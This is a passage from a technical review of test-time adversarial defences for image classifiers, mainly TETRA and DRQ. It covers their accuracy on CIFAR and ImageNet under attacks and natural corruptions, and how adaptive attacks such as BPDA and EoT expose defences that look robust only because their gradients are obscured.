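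| TETRA: distance moved, γ = 10 | 0 | 0.20 | class 0 |

The input is already at the point where confidence in class 0 is highest, so TETRA does not need to change it. Neither the width of the dip nor the value of γ affects this. DRQ rejects class 0 because confidence in that class collapses nearby.

TETRA therefore cannot correct an input at a local peak of confidence in the wrong class, even if the peak is narrow, but it can correct an input on the slope of such a peak if the correct class is closer.

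### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Blau and colleagues compared the methods on the full CIFAR-10 test set, using a ResNet-50 network adversarially trained against l2 perturbations of up to 0.5. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and on those attacked with AutoAttack. The 2025 paper added the second row, for a method that averages the network's outputs over flipped and cropped copies of the image.

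| Method | Clean | l-infinity 8/255 | l-infinity 16/255 | l2 0.5 | l2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier | 90.83 | 29.04 | 0.93 | 69.24 | 36.21 |
| Averaging over copies | 90.99 | 36.41 | 2.40 | 71.90 | 41.18 |
| DRQ | 88.79 | 45.37 | 7.09 | 77.56 | 51.28 |
| TETRA | 87.40 | 51.66 | 14.96 | 78.66 | 59.82 |

TETRA's lead over DRQ was only 1.1 points for the attack the network was trained to resist, but 6 to 9 points for the others. Three more CIFAR-10 networks gave broadly similar results. Across all four, TETRA beat DRQ by 0.6 to 1.4 points at the norm and radius used in training, but lost 1.4 to 2.8 points more clean accuracy than DRQ did. Under l2 attacks of size 1.0, TETRA led by 8.5 to 9.7 points on three networks. On the fourth, it led by 1.5 points under that attack and trailed DRQ by 2.2 points under the larger l-infinity attack.

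TETRA's advantage against larger attacks may come from having no fixed search radius. DRQ's radius matches the attack size used in training, so a larger attack can move the image too far for that radius to cover.

On CIFAR-100, TETRA loses much more clean accuracy. The larger of two networks scored 69.2% on clean images by itself, 69.1% with DRQ and 59.8% with TETRA. Under l-infinity attacks at 8/255, the figures were 36.9%, 44.0% and 44.7%. Under l2 attacks of size 1.0, they were 17.2%, 25.4% and 37.0%. TETRA is preferable to DRQ here only if such large attacks are common enough to outweigh its loss of more than nine points on clean images.

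For ImageNet, Blau and colleagues used FETRA, the version limited to the network's top-ranked classes. On four adversarially trained networks, it raised accuracy under l-infinity attacks of size 4/255 by 11 to 17 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 8 points. On a ResNet-50 trained for l2 perturbations of up to 3.0, for example, accuracy under an l2 attack of that size rose from 30.9% to 45.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 57.9% to 51.5%. They did not run DRQ on ImageNet because it takes too much computation.

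TETRA was also faster than DRQ in the 2025 timings. On CIFAR-10, the slowdown was 126 to 240 times for TETRA and 1,192 to 1,510 times for DRQ. DRQ's slowdowns were about 5 to 12 times as large as in the 2023 timings on the same three network designs, so these factors depend heavily on the hardware and code.

### How much depends on the settings

The supplement reports how TETRA's accuracy changes with its settings on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist l-infinity perturbations. Without a test-time defence, this network scores 87.3% on clean images, 60.8% at l-infinity 8/255 and 35.0% at l2 1.0.

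| Setting | Clean | l-infinity 8/255 | l2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (α = 0.1, γ = 300, 30 steps) | 84.86 | 66.96 | 53.32 |
| γ = 10 | 34.01 | 33.84 | 41.65 |
| γ = 1,000 | 79.47 | 63.63 | 42.41 |
| α = 1.0 | 73.78 | 63.78 | 47.10 |
| 10 steps | 70.28 | 61.67 | 49.21 |
| 100 steps | 84.88 | 67.01 | 53.34 |
| Top two classes only | 86.37 | 66.45 | 49.67 |

When γ is too small, the penalty probably stops none of the searches. Each search can then move up to 3 away from the input in 30 steps of 0.1, so the distances for different classes become too similar to be useful. When α is too large, the search steps back and forth across the point where the gradients cancel, which makes the final distance inaccurate. Running more than 30 steps changes almost nothing.

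At a radius of 8/255, TETRA keeps most of its gain when restricted to the network's two most likely classes, so it mostly works by deciding between those two.

Anyone reimplementing the method should check how the code scales γ. The ImageNet settings use values of 3,000 or more, and the supplement shows an image that moved by 13.78 towards a wrong class. By the formula for d_i, this would require an implausibly large cross-entropy gradient, of length 41,000 or more. If the penalty averages the squared changes over the image's 150,528 values instead of summing them, the required length is around 1 or less.

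Blau and colleagues tuned α and γ separately for each classifier but ran DRQ with its published settings, which gives TETRA an advantage in the comparison. In the 2025 paper, they say users can adjust α to trade clean accuracy for accuracy under attack without retraining.

Their evidence for the l2 distance is weak. They compared it with the l1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) and with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. The l1 and LPIPS results agree to two decimal places in 17 of 20 cases, which suggests a mistake in the code or the table. On the network in the table above, LPIPS gave lower clean accuracy than l2 (81.0% against 84.9%) but higher accuracy at l2 1.0 (59.3% against 53.3%). The LPIPS run used a step size 15 times as large, so the distance measure may not have caused either difference.

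### What AutoAttack was aimed at

All the AutoAttack results above come from oblivious attacks. Blau and colleagues computed the adversarial images against the base classifier alone and then passed them to TETRA or DRQ. The 2025 paper justifies this choice by calling an attack on the full methods "computationally impossible".

That is an overstatement. A 100-step attack that reran TETRA at every step would need about 30,000 gradient steps per CIFAR-10 image. Obtaining exact gradients through the searches would take several times as much computation, but a researcher could still do it for a few hundred images.

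The results therefore do not show which method is more robust against an informed attacker. TETRA may be vulnerable to such an attacker because it measures every distance from the input, which the attacker controls. Schwinn and colleagues designed DRQ to explore the predicted class in order to avoid this weakness.

Exact distances would protect TETRA's answer against small enough attacks. Suppose TETRA measured the exact l2 distance from the input to the nearest image that the network assigns to each class with some required confidence. By the triangle inequality, an attack of size e could change each distance by at most e, so it could not change the answer if the correct class were closer than every other class by more than 2e. If the distances for the salt shaker were exact, the gap of 3.14 between "salt shaker" and "vase" would rule out a switch to "vase" for attacks smaller than 1.57.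 The ImageNet tests use larger l2 attacks, of 3.0 and 6.0. TETRA's real distances offer no such guarantee because they come from a penalised local search.

Tests with attacks computed on other networks also suggest that TETRA's gains under AutoAttack depend on how AutoAttack makes its images. Blau and colleagues tested two adversarially trained ImageNet networks against three of these transfer attacks, with an l-infinity size of 16/255. The attacks reduced the accuracy of the undefended networks by 8 to 16 points, and TETRA recovered only 0.9 to 2.2 points, or 7% to 17% of the loss. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, it had recovered 34% to 48% of the loss on four ImageNet networks. The comparison is rough because the transfer attacks allowed larger changes and the test images were different, but TETRA appears to help most when an attack has pushed the image just past the base classifier's own boundary.

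### Robustness quantification

DRQ and TETRA change the input and keep the model fixed. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) instead keeps the input fixed and measures how much the model's probabilities could change before its prediction changed.

Another measure is how much error in a model's probabilities a prediction could withstand. The model may have learned the wrong probabilities, either from too little data or because conditions have changed since training. The size of this error is hard to estimate because it depends on data that nobody has, but the amount a prediction could withstand can be calculated without knowing the actual error. A prediction that could withstand a large error counts as reliable.

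The original method is for generative classifiers, which model the joint probability p(c, f) of each class c and set of features f. It surrounds this distribution with a set of similar distributions and enlarges the set until one of them predicts a different class. The set's size at that point is the robustness of the prediction. Detavernier and De Bock tested the idea mainly on naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent within each class. Their robustness measures still identified unreliable predictions when training data were scarce or the test data came from a different distribution, while standard measures of uncertainty became less useful. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) gives a general way to calculate such values by finding the smallest root of a function that never increases.

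Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, extended the approach to any classifier that outputs class probabilities, including neural networks. If p_1 is the probability of the most likely class and p_2 that of the runner-up, the robustness of the prediction is

r = (p_1 − p_2) / p_1 = 1 − p_2/p_1

The formula follows from the distance used to compare two distributions. Suppose we multiply each outcome's probability by some factor to get a second distribution, and the largest factor is k times the smallest. The distance between the two distributions is then 1 − 1/k. For the runner-up to become as probable as the top class, its factor must be p_1/p_2 times the top class's, so k must be at least p_1/p_2. A distribution with exactly this k exists, so the smallest distance is 1 − p_2/p_1.

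This measure can rank predictions differently from confidence. With probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, r is 0.2. With 30% for one class and 5% for each of 14 others, r is 0.83, although the top class has a lower probability. With only two classes, r increases with confidence, so it ranks predictions in the same order as confidence does.

For a network with a softmax output, r equals 1 − exp(−(z_1 − z_2)), where z_1 and z_2 are the two largest logits. Computing r therefore takes a single forward pass and uses no information about nearby images. At t = 0 in the dip, r is 0.75 however narrow the dip is. An adversarial image that the network misclassifies with 99% confidence has an r of almost 1. Lassance and De Bock warn that the measure can favour overconfident predictions and recommend calibrating the model first, so that its probabilities match how often it is right.

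The main application is to choose between classifiers for each input. When two models disagree about an input, a rule compares their robustness values to decide which one to use. One version of the rule, RS-D, sets the switching point to maximise accuracy on validation data. The other, RS-I, sets it where switching gives the largest accuracy gain on the inputs above that point.

RS-D and RS-I were tested on 15 tabular datasets with three kinds of decision-tree ensemble. RS-D was more accurate than the single model with the best validation accuracy on 10 datasets, and RS-I on 11. The best competing selection methods beat that model on 10. When 5% of the training and validation labels were randomly changed, RS-D beat the single model on nine datasets and RS-I on 12, while no competing method did so on more than seven. The improvements over the single model were small, at most about half a percentage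 point on any dataset.

*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats robustness and uncertainty as different aspects of reliability and examines combining them. Lassance and De Bock note that a combined measure sometimes tracks accuracy better than either alone. For a single classifier, however, such a measure can only flag a doubtful prediction. A system needs a second model or a search like those DRQ and TETRA perform to replace the prediction with another class.

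## Accuracy on corrupted, rotated and unusual images

The attacks in the previous sections change an image only within a small, fixed limit, which natural shifts can exceed. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* notes that rotation, translation, blur and changes of contrast fall outside the usual model of small pixel-level perturbations. DRQ searches only a small ball around the input, so it usually cannot reach the unaltered image. In tests by Schwinn and colleagues, it still improved accuracy by up to 17.57 percentage points on rotated images, but by little more than two points at most on corrupted images.

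### Test images and networks

Schwinn and colleagues used only published, pre-trained classifiers for these tests. For CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, they used 1,000 images per corruption at the strongest level, severity 5. They also rotated ordinary test images by random angles of up to 20 degrees in either direction, and separately shifted them by up to 4 pixels horizontally and vertically (20 pixels for the larger ImageNet images). On ImageNet, DRQ compared only the network's top ten classes, so it could not recover a correct class ranked eleventh or lower.

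The table names each network after the first author of the work it comes from. The Wong, Gowal and Rice networks had adversarial training. Schwinn and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 version of the Wong network to tune DRQ. The Hendrycks networks were trained on heavily distorted copies of the training images, without adversarial training. Each cell gives percentage accuracy without and with DRQ. DRQ uses the same norm as the network's adversarial training, or l2 for the Hendrycks networks.

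| Network and DRQ norm | Clean | Corrupted | Rotated | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wong, l-infinity | 83.34 → 82.44 | 66.41 → 68.44 | 43.74 → 61.31 | 59.08 → 61.23 |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal, l-infinity | 89.48 → 89.22 | 72.58 → 73.12 | 51.93 → 64.56 | 78.16 → 78.46 |
| CIFAR-10, Rice, l2 | 88.67 → 88.84 | 71.96 → 73.20 | 43.49 → 56.20 | 63.96 → 65.55 |
| CIFAR-10, Hendrycks, l2 | 95.08 → 95.28 | 81.33 → 81.88 | 74.93 → 87.66 | 92.08 → 92.61 |
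| CIFAR-100, Rice, l-infinity | not reported | 35.09 → 36.12 | 33.73 → 41.25 | 45.07 → 45.35 |
| ImageNet, Wong, l-infinity | 53.8 → 53.8 | 22.82 → 23.25 | 21.83 → 28.80 | 42.51 → 42.80 |
| ImageNet, Hendrycks, l2 | 75.8 → 75.8 | 56.86 → 57.48 | 53.59 → 56.73 | 70.83 → 71.54 |

The gains on the two collections of unusual ImageNet pictures were also small. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose from 1.6% to 2.1% for the Wong network and from 3.76% to 4.5% for the Hendrycks network. On ImageNet-R, which contains art and cartoons, it rose from 31.4% to 33.3% for the Wong network and from 46.8% to 47.0% for the Hendrycks network.

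The results chart in the conference talk by Schwinn and colleagues shows only the Wong networks, which gained more accuracy on corruptions, rotations and ImageNet-R than any other network tested. The chart therefore makes the defence look more effective than the full results do. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Gowal and Hendrycks networks gained only about a quarter as much as the Wong network.

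### The wrong norm can lower accuracy

The paper's text and its tables disagree about how often DRQ did harm. According to the text, both versions of DRQ beat the base classifier on the corrupted and unusual images in all but two cases. The table of results has three exceptions, all with the l-infinity version:

- the Rice network on CIFAR-10-C, where accuracy fell from 71.96% to 70.08%;
- the Hendrycks network on ImageNet-R, where it fell from 46.8% to 45.2%;
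- the Hendrycks network on ImageNet-C, where it fell from 56.86% to 56.48%.

The text mentions only the ImageNet network's decrease, which it calls slight, and omits the largest of the three. Accuracy also fell in four cases in the tests on rotated and translated images, by no more than one point each.

All seven decreases occurred with the norm that the table above does not use for that network. Users can easily avoid this with an adversarially trained network, because they know which norm its training used. The choice of l2 for the Hendrycks networks is less well supported, because Schwinn and colleagues made it by looking at these same results. The choice has a large effect on rotated CIFAR-10 images, where the l2 version raised the Hendrycks network's accuracy by 12.73 points and the l-infinity version lowered it by 0.93. Schwinn and colleagues do not explain this difference.

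### Clean accuracy

On clean images, the changes in the table range from a loss of 0.90 points to a gain of 0.20. The largest loss is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists the Wong network's clean accuracy with l-infinity DRQ as 81.16% instead of 82.44%, which would make the loss 2.18 points.

Blau and colleagues found slightly larger losses when they ran DRQ on the full CIFAR test sets. Clean accuracy fell on all six of their adversarially trained networks, by 0.03 to 2.04 points, and four of the six lost less than one point. For these networks, the loss on clean images is small, about the same size as DRQ's typical gain on corrupted ones. A user who expects mostly clean images could therefore end up with lower accuracy overall.

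### Why rotations gain most

Schwinn and colleagues report the large gains on rotated images without explaining them. The gains don't seem to arise only because rotation causes more errors for DRQ to correct. The Wong network for ImageNet lost almost as much accuracy to corruption (31 points) as to rotation (32 points), but DRQ recovered 7 points of the rotation loss and less than half a point of the corruption loss. On CIFAR-10, rotation did cause more errors, and the Wong network lost 40 points to rotation and 17 to corruption.

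The distance that pixels move also does not explain why rotations gain more than translations. If the random angles and shifts were uniformly distributed, a rotation moved the average pixel of a CIFAR image by about two pixels and a translation by about three, while both moved the average pixel of an ImageNet image by about 15.

Resampling may explain the gain on rotated images, though this is conjecture. Shifting an image by a whole number of pixels doesn't change the surviving pixel values, but rotating it requires new values for positions that fall between the old pixels. Depending on the method, this makes edges jagged or blurred. If these fine artefacts cause many of the errors on rotated images, a small pixel-level search could offset them even though it cannot undo the rotation. Rotating the same images with several resampling methods would test this, since the gain should depend on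 the method.

Another possible explanation is the network's confidence. A tilted truck still has all the features of a truck, so the network may detect some evidence for the right class, and its prediction of the wrong one may be weak and easily changed. Heavy fog or blur removes those features, which may put the region of the correct class beyond the reach of DRQ's search. This explanation would fit DRQ's premises, but testing it requires measuring how robust the right and wrong classes are around rotated and corrupted images. Schwinn and colleagues checked whether DRQ's search moves against the perturbation in attacked images, but they report no such check for natural shifts.

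The average over corruptions may also hide large differences. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) studied other test-time methods on CIFAR-10-C and found average gains of 26 to 28 points on noise but only about 5 on weather effects. Schwinn and colleagues give no results for individual corruptions, so DRQ's two-point gain on the Wong network could combine a useful improvement on some corruptions with losses on others.

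### How far to trust half a point

On 1,000 images, a difference of half a percentage point is five images, which is too few to support a conclusion from any single corruption, but the published figures average over many corruptions. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) describes CIFAR-10-C as having 15 test corruptions and 4 validation corruptions. Schwinn and colleagues do not say whether they included the validation corruptions. If they used only the 15 test corruptions, they tested 15,000 images, and the Hendrycks network's gain of 0.55 points corresponds to about 83 more correct answers.

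Whether the net gain of 83 images could be due to chance depends on how many labels DRQ changed. Suppose DRQ corrected b labels and introduced c new errors. The net gain is b − c, and its standard error is roughly √(b + c) if the images are independent. If b + c were 5% of the images, or 750, the standard error would be 27 and the gain would be three times as large, which is unlikely to be chance. At 10%, the standard error would be 39 and the gain would be only just distinguishable from zero. The paper gives neither b nor c, and no error bars.

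The images are not fully independent either, because CIFAR-10-C applies every corruption to the same photographs. If Schwinn and colleagues used the same 1,000 photographs each time, the true uncertainty is larger. In the extreme case, where DRQ has the same effect on a photograph under every corruption, the effective sample would be only 1,000 images and the gain would be five or six images. If corrections and new errors together made up 5% of the sample, the standard error would be about seven images, so chance could easily produce the whole gain.

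For the adversarially trained networks, DRQ in the training norm raised accuracy in all 17 comparisons on natural shifts. This consistency is better evidence than any one of the small differences. The comparisons share networks and photographs, so they are weaker evidence than 17 independent experiments, but a method with no effect would be unlikely to come out ahead in all of them. DRQ probably helps adversarially trained networks a little on most natural shifts. The size of the gain for a given network and dataset is much less certain when the reported figure is around half a point.

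The gains on rotated CIFAR-10 images are too large to be explained by sampling error. All four networks gained more than 12 points with DRQ. The standard error would be only about three points even if the test used just 1,000 images and DRQ changed whether each one was classified correctly.

### Adding a denoiser

Schwinn and colleagues also placed a denoiser in front of the Wong network on CIFAR-10-C. They trained the denoiser, a 17-layer network, for 40 epochs (passes through the training set) to remove Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 from CIFAR-10 images. The corrupted image goes through the denoiser first, and DRQ then searches around the denoised image.

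| | Base classifier | DRQ, l-infinity | DRQ, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without denoiser | 66.41% | 68.44% | 67.32% |
| With denoiser | 67.98% | 70.74% | 69.92% |

The denoiser alone added 1.57 points and l-infinity DRQ alone added 2.03. Together they added 4.33, slightly more than the sum. The two methods seem to correct mostly different errors, or the denoiser may bring some images close enough to their correct class for DRQ to find it. Noise of the strength used in training has an l2 size of about 5.5 on a CIFAR image, more than five times DRQ's l2 search radius for this network, so DRQ alone could not remove it.

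The denoiser had an advantage on this test because three of the 15 main corruptions are types of noise. It also needs training images, whereas one of DRQ's main attractions is that it needs only the finished classifier. *Back to the Source* (2022) extends the idea of repairing the input by using a diffusion model to adapt each shifted image before classification. Like DRQ, it can handle images one at a time.

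### No gain on ordinarily trained networks

Schwinn and colleagues present DRQ in their abstract as a way to improve the robustness of any differentiable pre-trained model. The exception, mentioned earlier, is networks trained without adversarial training or extra data augmentation. They report in an appendix that DRQ made no considerable difference to these networks on any dataset, but they give no accuracy figures there.

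The direct cause is probably the calibrated search radius, which was orders of magnitude smaller than for adversarially trained networks. A hundredth of the usual 16/255 would be less than a fifth of one brightness step. A search that small covers little more than the two sides of the nearest boundary, so it gives DRQ no basis for changing the network's prediction.

Mickisch and colleagues help explain why the radius is so small. In their experiments, the decision boundary kept moving towards natural images during ordinary training, even in late epochs when the network already made few errors. Adversarial training appeared able to prevent this.

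A larger radius may not fix this, since a large fixed radius probably caused the collapse in clean accuracy that Blau and colleagues saw on an ordinary network. An intermediate radius might work, but neither team reports searching for one.

The claim about any pre-trained model is therefore true only in that the algorithm will run on any of them. Schwinn and colleagues' conclusion that DRQ was most effective on models that were already adversarially robust is closer to the evidence. Such robustness is not strictly necessary for natural shifts, since the Hendrycks network for CIFAR-10 had none under their attacks and still became more accurate on rotated images. But that network also had special training, and most classifiers that a user might want to repair at test time have had neither that nor adversarial training.

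Other test-time methods make ordinary networks much more accurate on corrupted images. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on all 10,000 images for each corruption. At severity 5, its accuracy was 56.49%. Many networks rescale their intermediate values using averages recorded during training. Recomputing these averages on each batch of 200 test images raised accuracy to 79.56%. TENT, which also adjusts a few weights to make the predictions more certain, reached 81.42%.

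These methods need a batch of similarly corrupted images, while DRQ needs only one image. *Back to the Source* reports that adapting the model works less well with small batches or mixed corruptions. For a stream of similarly corrupted images, though, these methods need far less computation than DRQ, and they raised accuracy by more than 20 points on a kind of network that DRQ does not help. Schwinn and colleagues did not compare DRQ with them, saying that such methods have different requirements and address only natural shifts.

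Guha Majumdar and Saha also tested all five severity levels. Each adaptation method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, mainly under mild changes such as slight fog, where the network was already at least 90% accurate. Schwinn and colleagues tested DRQ only on clean images and images corrupted at severity 5, so its effect on mildly corrupted images is unknown.

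No independent group appears to have published a test of DRQ on corrupted, rotated or unusual images. Blau and colleagues re-ran the method only on clean and attacked images. The gains on rotated images most need repeating, because they are by far the largest and nobody has explained them.

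## Attacks that know about the defence

Most of the robust accuracies given so far for DRQ and TETRA come from attacks on only the base classifier. An attacker who knows about the defence can run it while building the attack and look for images that the defended classifier gets wrong. This is difficult when the defence itself includes a search, and weak attacks of this kind have made many defences look far more robust than they are.

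### Why a search inside a defence misleads attacks

PGD needs the gradient, which measures how a small change to the input would change the output. In a defence like DRQ, the output depends on the points reached after dozens of search steps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways a defence can make the gradient unreliable, and a search inside the defence can cause all three.

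Some operations have no useful derivative. A typical search moves each pixel value up or down by a fixed step, depending on the sign of the gradient. A small change to the input leaves nearly all of these signs unchanged, so the derivative gives no information about how a larger change would affect the search. The final choice of the best class has the same problem.

An attacker can make the search differentiable by using the gradient itself instead of its sign, but the search is so long that the attack's own gradient, backpropagated through it, either nearly vanishes or becomes very unstable. DRQ runs 40 steps in sequence for each class, and the chain rule multiplies their effects. Shrinking the gradient by 20% at every step would leave about 0.013% of it, while enlarging it by 25% at every step would make it about 7,500 times larger.

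Randomness is the third cause. Many defences start their search at a random point, so a perturbation that works for one starting point may fail for another.

Slow defences are also harder to attack in practice, because each step of the attack has to run the whole defence. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues that this does not make them secure, because a classifier is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. The paper examined nine defences that were presented at a 2018 conference as robust against white-box attackers, but without a proof. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

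### Ways to attack through a search

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) works best when the defence changes the image only slightly. Let g(x) be the image that the defence produces from x, and let f be the network that classifies it. Since g(x) is close to x, the attacker treats g as if it returned its input unchanged, but only when computing the gradient:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

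To avoid differentiating through the search, the attacker runs the real defence at each step, computes the gradient at the defence's output image and applies that gradient to the original image. The forward pass has to stay exact, because simplifying both passes made the attack much weaker or useless in the cases that *Obfuscated Gradients* examined.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image to a more probable one nearby. The paper claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network. It dismissed attacks on the full system, arguing that the gradients would vanish and the computation would take too long. An attack using BPDA reduced the accuracy to 9%.

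Averaging over random draws (EoT) works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. Another of the 2018 defences resized and padded each image at random, and the paper proposing it called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". EoT reduced that defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Blau and colleagues later wrote that they had not attacked TETRA as a whole because doing so was "computationally impossible".

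BPDA combines easily with averaging over random draws. The earlier paper *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) used both, with 500 draws, to test its own defence, which runs an adversarial search on the input.

Decision-based attacks and transfer attacks from the base classifier don't need the defence's gradient. Decision-based attacks use only labels, so misleading confidences cannot affect them. RayS, a decision-based attack for l-infinity perturbations, searches for the direction in which the smallest perturbation changes the label.

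### Nine defences tested again

Croce and colleagues applied these techniques to nine adaptive test-time defences. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as percentages, under l-infinity perturbations of 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control). The first five defences used an adversarially trained base classifier.

| Defence | What it does at test time | Reported | Re-measured | Base classifier alone |
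|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | passes features through a layer designed to settle at stable points | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Hedge Defense | moves the image to raise the total loss over all classes | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Anti-Adversary | moves the image to raise confidence in the predicted class | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| AID-purifier | moves the image until a second network rates it as clean | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
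| Contrastive purification | moves the image to restore structure typical of natural images | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Closed-loop control | corrects the network's activations layer by layer | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Self-supervised purification | moves the image until altered copies get similar outputs | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| ATLD+ | moves the image one step towards what a second network rates as clean | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
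| Score-based purification | adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

The 34.5% for closed-loop control is the figure that Croce and colleagues got when they repeated the original test. The original paper reported 50%.

None of the five defences with a robust base classifier improved on it, and four did slightly worse. This can happen because moving an image sometimes turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and an informed attacker can look for images where it does. The other four defences did better than their base classifiers, but three stayed below 13% accuracy. The fourth, score-based purification, reached 33.7%, which is still well below what adversarial training achieves.

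The most effective attack differed between defences. BPDA succeeded against self-supervised purification only after Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over the intermediate images of the search, which pushed the whole search towards a wrong class. The original test of score-based purification had also used BPDA, although the defence did not require it. An attack using exact gradients, averaged over 200 random draws, roughly halved the reported accuracy.

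Several of the original evaluations shared a simpler mistake. They ran AutoAttack on a robust base classifier and passed the results to the defence. AutoAttack's standard code returns the unmodified image when it fails to fool a classifier, so they tested the defence mostly on clean images. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% on images produced this way, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues instead passed on the most damaging perturbation found for each image, even if it had not fooled the base classifier.

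If Blau and colleagues used the standard code unchanged in their oblivious tests of TETRA and DRQ, their results for both methods are too high for the same reason.

### Hedge Defense

Hedge Defense is the closest of the nine to DRQ, because it also uses gradients to search for a better answer near the input. In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) began by observing that attacked images are often fragile. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the FAB attack reduced accuracy to 0.04%, and adding random noise to the attacked images restored it to 84%. FAB makes minimal perturbations, which leave images just across the decision boundary. The same noise restored no accuracy against PGD, which continues past the boundary.

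They also measured how stable an adversarially trained network's right and wrong answers were. PGD fooled this network on 2,908 images and failed on 5,584. They then attacked all these images again, this time trying to change whatever label the network gave. The second attack changed 99% of the wrong labels but only 46% of the correct ones, and two thirds of the images with wrong labels returned to the right class. This is good evidence for DRQ's premise that wrong answers are less robust than right ones, at least when the attacker had no reason to make the wrong answers robust.

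Hedge Defense exploits the difference with a single search. From a random starting point, it takes 20 steps to find the image x″ within 8/255 of the input that maximises

Σ_c −log p_c(x″)

It then returns the network's label for that image. The sum runs over all classes, so the search attacks every class at once. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes the loss flatter for the correct class, so the correct class should survive the search while the wrong class loses confidence. They also show that maximising the sum is the same as moving away from a prediction that gives every class equal confidence.

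The softmax function makes the first explanation doubtful. With two classes, the sum is −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows in both directions. If the network gives a wrong class 60% confidence, a small step uphill makes it more confident in that class. The search can correct the error only if the random start or a large step carries the image across the boundary. (The two-class example by Wu and colleagues avoids this because it lowers two raw scores that do not have to add up to one.)

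With more classes, the sum also grows when an unlikely class becomes even less likely. If the confidences change from 50%, 45% and 5% to 45%, 54% and 1%, the sum rises from 4.5 to 6.0 and the top two classes change places. Hedge Defense may therefore work mainly by moving the input towards sharper predictions, which an attacker can also create around a wrong class.

Wu and colleagues attacked the full defence with a method equivalent to BPDA, except that it did not average over the random starting points. On one network it lowered the defended accuracy only from 66.4% to 65.8%, compared with 63.2% for the base classifier. An earlier version of the attack, which inserted a single defensive step after each attack step, was so weak that accuracy rose above 80%. They concluded that a fair evaluation should leave the defence out when generating attacks, because including it makes the attacks much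 weaker. But if an attack gets weaker when it uses more information, that is a sign of obfuscated gradients, and the usual response is to improve the attack.

Croce and colleagues designed an attack that takes Hedge Defense into account. At each attack step, they ran the defence for five steps instead of 20, from four random starting points, and averaged the resulting gradients. They targeted five wrong classes in turn, with 50 attack steps for each, which took about 6,000 gradient computations per image. They then tested the attacked images on the full 20-step defence. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 images for three base classifiers, each named after its paper's first author.

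| Base classifier | No defence | Hedge Defense, attack on the base classifier | Hedge Defense, attack through the defence | Worst of both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Carmon | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

Hedge Defense appears to gain 3 to 9 points against an oblivious attack. The informed attack removes all of that gain on two networks and leaves the third network 2 points below its base classifier. These results are strong evidence that the defence does not help, but only weak evidence that it does harm, because 2 points are only 20 images.

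### Anti-Adversary

*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021) places an extra layer in front of the network. It first finds the network's label for the input, ŷ(x), and then shifts the image by the amount γ that minimises the loss for that label:

g(x) = f(x + γ), where γ = argmin over ζ of L(f(x + ζ), ŷ(x))

In practice the layer takes two gradient steps. The idea is to cancel an attack that is trying to lower the network's confidence.

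The layer cannot make a classifier more robust, because it moves each image to a point where the network is more confident in the label it already gives. If an attacked image is already labelled "airplane", the layer raises the network's confidence in "airplane". Except in rare cases where a step is too large and overshoots, every input keeps its label, so the decision boundary does not move and any image that fools the base classifier also fools the defended one.

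The defence changes only the classifier's confidences, which become high almost everywhere, so the loss becomes nearly flat. This gives PGD a poor gradient and leaves almost no difference in score between good and bad guesses for a score-based attack such as Square. Both attacks fail more often, which accounts for the reported 79.2%.

Croce and colleagues confirmed this with RayS, an attack that ignores confidences. With 10,000 queries per image, it lowered the accuracy of both the base classifier and the defended one to 66.6%. Transferring PGD images from the base classifier lowered both to 63.7%. The original evaluation had included decision-based attacks, but they lowered accuracy only from 88% to 86%, so they were probably misconfigured or stopped too early.

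Researchers continue to propose defences that alter the loss an attacker observes. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that the leading runtime defence against score-based attacks was vulnerable to adaptive tactics. It proposes a replacement that introduces jumps into the loss to disrupt the attacker's search, and reports strong results on ImageNet even against adaptive attacks. Any such method also needs testing with transfer and decision-based attacks, which do not depend on that loss.

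### DRQ under attack

The argument against Anti-Adversary does not apply to DRQ, which can overrule the network and so does move the boundary. Whether it moves the boundary in the defender's favour is a matter for experiment. Schwinn and colleagues report these robust accuracies, counting an image as correct only if every attack in their set failed:

| Base classifier | No defence | DRQ, l-infinity | DRQ, l2 |
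|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wong (l-infinity training) | 43.37% | 48.52% | 43.39% |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal (l-infinity training) | 61.51% | 64.41% | 62.94% |
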